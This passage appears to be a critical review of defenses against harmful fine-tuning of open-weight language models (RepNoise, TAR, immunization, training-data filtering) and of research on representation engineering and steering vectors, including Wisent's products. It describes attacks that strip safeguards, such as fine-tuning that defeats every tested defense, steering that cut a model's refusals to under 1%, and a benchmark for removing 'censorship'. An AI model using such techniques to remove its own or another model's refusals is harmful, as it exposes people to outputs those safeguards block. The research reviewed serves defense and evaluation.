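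Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks without greatly reducing the model's ability. Another experiment gives some support to the idea that defenses can make attacks take more effort. The group weakened one attack by shortening it and mixing in mostly harmless data, then tuned two of the defenses against it. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82. A defense like this might help a company that controls fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can limit the training and screen out most harmful data, but it would do little for a model that anyone can download.

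In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and another defense, SEAM, could also fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

The November study takes up immunization by name, and cites the 2024 paper by Rosati, Bartoszcze and others for its conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, asked whether immunization prevents harmful training in general or only the particular training its designers had in mind. They tested four methods, mainly on image generators and image classifiers. One was the method from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They changed the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights one at a time, and measured the remaining protection as

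$$\text{protection} = 100 \times \frac{U(M) - U(M^*)}{U(M)}$$

where $U(M)$ is how well the original model performs the harmful task after the attack, and $U(M^*)$ is the same for the immunized model. Zero means that immunization made no difference. A negative number means that it helped the attacker.

For image generators, the harmful task was to imitate the style of one of five artists. IMMA gave between 18 and 24 points of protection under the expected attack, but its protection fell to between −2 and 13 points when the attacker used different data for the same style. The group tested the condition-number method on image classifiers. Its protection dropped slightly below zero on two of four datasets, but fell only from 36 to 27 points on a set of vehicle photographs. A defender would have had no way to know in advance how much protection would remain.

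Li and colleagues tested only one method, CLAMP, on language models, and all three models were small. After the expected attack, the immunized models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests. After an attack with data adapted to the immunized model, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 82%. The adapted data also made the attack more effective against the original models, and CLAMP's advantage over them mostly disappeared.

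The group could not restore the protection in image generators by preparing them for more kinds of attack. It tried immunizing them against several descriptions of an artist's work instead of one and, separately, against the learning rate the attacker would use. These results suggest that, for the methods tested, a defense often does not generalize even to new data for the same harmful task.

It is unclear how much of this applies to RepNoise, which, unlike most of the methods in the study, does not train a model against a simulated attacker. But RepNoise had shown a similar weakness to unfamiliar data in the original paper's tests.

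### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

All of these defenses try to change what a finished model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research organization EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to prevent the learning instead. They filtered the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern dangerous biology. In the stricter version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the other, they used a classifier to review the flagged documents for the final phase of training and kept those it rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

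The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of the best defenses applied after training. The group saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They used circuit breaking for comparison and did not test RepNoise.

Filtering also did well on the kind of test that RepNoise had done poorly on. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, their knowledge of dangerous biology did not improve. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had never learned the material and the circuit-broken models had only learned not to use it.

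The authors acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But they say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such data relates to an attack's success.

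A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. When the group put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The experiments relied on multiple-choice questions and on models less capable than others of their size.

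Filtering training data may not be a substitute for RepNoise against the harms RepNoise was built to stop. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. They found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. The 2024 tests of RepNoise mostly measured such tendencies. Developers also have to filter data before they train a model, whereas they can apply RepNoise to a finished one.

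## The 2025 survey of representation engineering and Bartoszcze's public views

Representation engineering means finding how a model represents a concept and using that to monitor or change the model's behavior. RepNoise uses it to obstruct later training. Most other methods try to change the model's answers directly, and many do not change the weights. In February 2025, Bartoszcze and colleagues posted their survey of the field, which includes a table of 40 methods. The nine authors acknowledge support from AI Safety Camp and a University of Warwick scholarship.

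### Reading a representation and changing it

The authors divide representation engineering into two steps. Representation reading finds the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, and representation control uses that pattern to change what the model does.

A researcher reads a representation by giving the model inputs that differ in one concept, such as honest and dishonest answers, and comparing the activations. They can then train a linear probe to tell the two groups of activations apart, or calculate the direction in which the groups differ.

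Both techniques rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in the space of its activations. An early sign came from models that turn single words into lists of numbers, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly "queen". The hypothesis has a weak form, that some concepts are encoded as directions, and a strong form, that all are. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much more support for the weak form and accept that there may therefore be no single technique that works for every concept.

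The basic method needs only school arithmetic. Real models use thousands of numbers per word at each layer, but suppose that a model uses two. A researcher writes two pairs of answers, each with one honest and one dishonest answer, and subtracts the dishonest activations from the honest ones. The differences are $(2,0)$ and $(4,-2)$, and their average is the steering vector:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2,0) + (4,-2)\big] = (3,-1)$$

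To make the model more honest, the researcher adds some multiple $\alpha$ of this vector to the activations while the model is answering. If the activations are $(0,2)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the result is

$$(0,2) + 0.5\,(3,-1) = (1.5,\,1.5)$$

With $\alpha = -0.5$ the result is $(-1.5, 2.5)$, and the model becomes less honest. Rosati had set out to avoid this symmetric control.

The researcher can also remove the direction altogether, by projecting it out of the activations $R$:

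$$R' = R - \frac{R \cdot v}{|v|^2}\,v = (1.5,\,1.5) - \tfrac{3}{10}(3,-1) = (0.6,\,1.8)$$

This does not restore the original $(0,2)$. Those activations already pointed slightly towards dishonesty, and projection removes that part too.

Now suppose the same model represents formality by the sum of the two numbers. Steering towards honesty raised the sum from 2 to 3, so the answers would also become more formal. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn of such side effects and discuss the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If this is true, many directions have to overlap, and changing one concept can alter others.

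### The families of methods

The averaging method in the example is called Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA. It belongs to the survey's largest family of methods, most of which add a fixed vector and differ in how they find it. Activation Addition can work from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Inference-Time Intervention uses probes to choose which attention heads (components that pass information between words) to adjust. Conditional Activation Steering applies the vector only when the input resembles a type the developer wants to treat differently, such as legal questions.

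Other methods vary how strongly they steer the model as it generates text, or take a safety vector from one model and use it in another. Some are close to fine-tuning, such as representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains a small adjustment to the activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. ReFT uses 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning with few trainable parameters. Another family uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The last group is mixed and includes circuit breaking.

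Bartoszcze and his coauthors rate each method by whether later research found it less effective, whether it makes the model less fluent, and how widely its developers tested it. They consider CAA the most reliable of the simple vectors, but report that a method which tunes the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers beat CAA on every personalization task its developers tried. They call circuit breaking particularly effective for security. The ratings are of limited use because each combines all three criteria in one symbol, and a recent method may rate well only because nobody has yet tried to break it.

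### Where steering goes wrong

The most serious problem the survey describes is that steering can push a model the wrong way. The survey draws this from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), in which Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested CAA on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two models. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as they increased the vector's strength. In several datasets, that preference fell for almost half of the questions. Some of the variation was unrelated to the behavior. For example, a vector could work better when the target answer was labeled A than when it was labeled B, even though the group had balanced the labels when making the vector.

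Developers still cannot tell in advance which behaviors will respond to steering vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the ability to predict this from a description of the behavior as a long-term goal.

Multiple-choice tests can also make steering look more effective than it is. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used CAA to make a Llama 2 model more willing to accept changes to itself. The steered model agreed when they asked whether it authorized a change to a more formal tone and gave it the choices "yes" and "no". When they removed the choices, it answered that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

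Bartoszcze and colleagues also write that steering can harm a model's other abilities, sometimes lowering scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, by as much as 15 to 20%. Neither of the two papers they cite gives quite that figure. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), a vector meant to make a Llama 2 model safer lowered its score from 6.53 to 6.05 at medium strength and to 4.67 at high strength, losses of 7% and 28%. A footnote mentions a loss of one point, which would be about 15% and may be the source of the survey's 15%. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports a loss of less than 1% for its own method. It also mentions a drop of over 8% on MT-Bench, but for a model that had undergone adversarial training, a different technique. The survey is right that strong steering harms performance, but these papers don't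 show that 15 to 20% is a typical loss.

The survey also credits Stickland's method, KL-then-steer, with preventing 44% of jailbreak attacks. The method first trains the model to answer ordinary requests the same way with and without steering. Stickland and colleagues attribute the 44% to combining this method with safety fine-tuning. In their main table, KL-then-steer without safety fine-tuning reduced the jailbreak success rate only from 20.3% to about 17.6%.

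There is also no theory for choosing the settings. The studies in the survey built vectors from as few as one contrasting pair or as many as 10,000 examples, and applied them at strengths from 0.25 to 4. Researchers usually pick the layer by trying many. Most have worked with models of under 10 billion parameters, so their choices may not carry over to larger ones.

Raj (2026) tested a more disciplined search in *How Far Can You Steer?*, choosing CAA settings for seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fixing them before testing them on new data. A setting passed if the behavior still moved the intended way and the model lost no more than a set amount of accuracy on each of three general benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings passed, compared with 72.7% at three points. The changes in behavior carried over well to new multiple-choice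 questions, so settings failed the strictest limit mainly because they reduced benchmark accuracy too much. Even settings that passed could damage abilities outside the three benchmarks, and their effects carried over unevenly to free-form answers.

The last problem is dual use. Bartoszcze and colleagues write that anyone can easily reverse a beneficial intervention, and that steering vectors can undo a model's safeguards. One method in their table cut a Llama 2 model's refusals of harmful prompts from 20% to under 1%. They call for ways to embed a beneficial representation so that nobody can reverse it, a goal close to that of the camp project a year earlier.

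### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In the survey, Bartoszcze and colleagues call prompting less powerful and harder to interpret than representation engineering, and they write that steering can take a model further than fine-tuning can. They do not cite *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison then available, which had appeared a month earlier. *AxBench* tested methods on 500 concepts with two Gemma 2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters.

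Their benchmark has two parts, which correspond roughly to reading and control. In the first, a method has to detect whether a text contains a concept. The score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the second, the method has to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the combined score is low if any of the three is low. Wu and colleagues did not use the two kinds of fine-tuning for detection.

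| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a form of ReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the group's new method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference, as in CAA | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These results support the survey's claims about reading, since simple linear methods detect concepts at least as well as asking a language model does. They also support its preference for mean differences over principal components, another way to extract a direction from the same activations. They contradict its claims about control, because prompting scored almost four times as high as the mean-difference vector. A method that detects concepts well may still steer poorly, since the linear probe was among the best methods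 for detection and among the worst for steering.

How badly representation engineering as a whole did depends on which methods it includes. LoReFT, which came second, is fine-tuning according to Wu and colleagues but representation engineering according to Bartoszcze and colleagues. The concepts tested may also have put simple vectors at a disadvantage. Many were narrow, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that steering gets worse as the goal becomes more specific. Vectors might do better with broad traits such as honesty.

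Sparse autoencoders have since come close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, achieved this by using labeled data to select and name the features. The survey's statement that sparse autoencoders are not good for identifying steering vectors therefore looks too broad, though LoRA itself was well behind prompting on that benchmark.

The experiments by Stickland and colleagues are more relevant to safety than AxBench. Instructing the model to be cautious reduced jailbreak success to 11.6%, lower than any steering vector did, but it also made the model refuse so many harmless requests that its MT-Bench score fell to 3.54. Fine-tuning reduced jailbreak success to 14.3% and kept the score at 6.43, better on both measures than steering the original model at any strength they tried, but developers can adjust steering or switch it off for each request.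 Stickland and colleagues recommend adding steering to fine-tuning but do not think steering can replace it.

### Two first surveys in one week

Bartoszcze and colleagues call their survey the first to review work on representation engineering. In the same week, Jan Wehner, who had been on the camp team with Bartoszcze, and four co-authors posted *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi et al., 2025), which they call the first comprehensive survey. Neither group could reasonably have known of the other's final text.

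The two surveys differ more in method. Wehner and colleagues reviewed over 130 papers and explain in an appendix how they searched and what they included. They describe every method as a sequence of three choices: how to identify a representation, what shape to assume it has, and how to change it. This makes it easier to see which part of a method is new. Bartoszcze and colleagues mostly describe methods one by one. They cover more topics, including activation patching, which Wehner's group leaves out, and the problems of steering models that handle images and video.

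Both are optimistic about steering compared with its rivals. Wehner and colleagues conclude from the published comparisons that it tends to control behavior better than prompting or fine-tuning, and tends not to degrade a model's abilities much. AxBench's results are hard to reconcile with the first conclusion. Part of the explanation may be that many of the comparisons come from papers proposing a steering method, whose authors have an interest in its doing well. Wehner and colleagues still name reliability as an unsolved problem. Two of them, Daniel Tan and David Krueger, had worked on the two critical studies from 2024.

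The survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues is least reliable on RepNoise. It repeats the claim that the defense removes harmful information, but mentions neither the limits described in the original paper nor the December 2024 re-evaluation. The re-evaluation came out only two months before the survey, which left little time to update a long text, but Bartoszcze already knew about the original limits because he co-authored the RepNoise paper.

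### Bartoszcze's case for opening the black box

Bartoszcze made a bolder case in a post announcing the survey on February 26, 2025, arguing that a language model is a very complex function that produces the next word, and that people can analyze and control functions. Bartoszcze rejects the idea that such models will always be black boxes and compares them to cars. A car owner would not accept a mechanic's excuse that the car has too many parts to fix. A mechanic can repair the radiator without knowing every atom in the engine, and a researcher may be able to correct a network's behavior without explaining every part of it.

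The analogy is a fair defense of working with high-level concepts, and the success of simple probes at detecting them partly supports it. It is weaker as an argument about control. A mechanic can replace a radiator without expecting the brakes to change, but if superposition is right, concepts in a network are not separate in this way. Bartoszcze suggests that larger models may eventually have room to encode every feature separately, but offers no evidence for this.

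The post also claims that interventions can make models "hallucination-free", meaning that they would stop stating falsehoods with confidence. The survey does not support this. It reports methods that reduce hallucination, mostly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Researchers often derive the steering vector from one part of that test and evaluate it on the rest, in multiple-choice form. Pres and colleagues found that Inference-Time Intervention made true statements more likely and some false ones less likely, but this does not eliminate errors. The post also suggests that researchers could fully control a model, but on some datasets steering backfires almost half the time. Later in the post, Bartoszcze acknowledges lost performance, improvised settings and unreliable evaluation, but argues that newer techniques already ease these problems.

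Bartoszcze writes in the post that companies and leading laboratories are increasingly unlikely to accept a slowdown in AI development to give safety research time. Bartoszcze therefore proposes speeding up work on tools that diagnose and edit models, so that people can catch problems as the models grow. The claim about a slowdown is a prediction of what developers will accept, and has little bearing on whether a slowdown would be desirable. The proposal also works only if the tools improve at least as fast as the models, and Bartoszcze gives no reason to expect that they will.

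### Wisent

Bartoszcze founded Wisent to turn these methods into products. In the launch text, he writes as a solo founder and offers users full control over a model's outputs. Users could combine characteristics, each with its own control vector (another name for a steering vector), into a persona to chat with or use in their own software. He advertises models that are safe and "hallucination-free", as well as models that are happy or depressed. In a job advertisement, *Founding ML Engineer*, Wisent describes a broader business of open-source safeguards, an editable chatbot for consumers and diagnostic tools for companies. There the company promises to "drastically reduce hallucinations", which is closer to what the research supports, but it gives no test results.

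Wisent offers a free version of its software on GitHub that users can run themselves. It is intended to stop harmful outputs and hallucinations at the level of the model's activations. The company has also published UncensorBench, a benchmark for how effectively a method removes a model's "censorship". The benchmark illustrates the dual-use problem, since a technique that lifts unwanted restrictions may also remove refusals that protect people.
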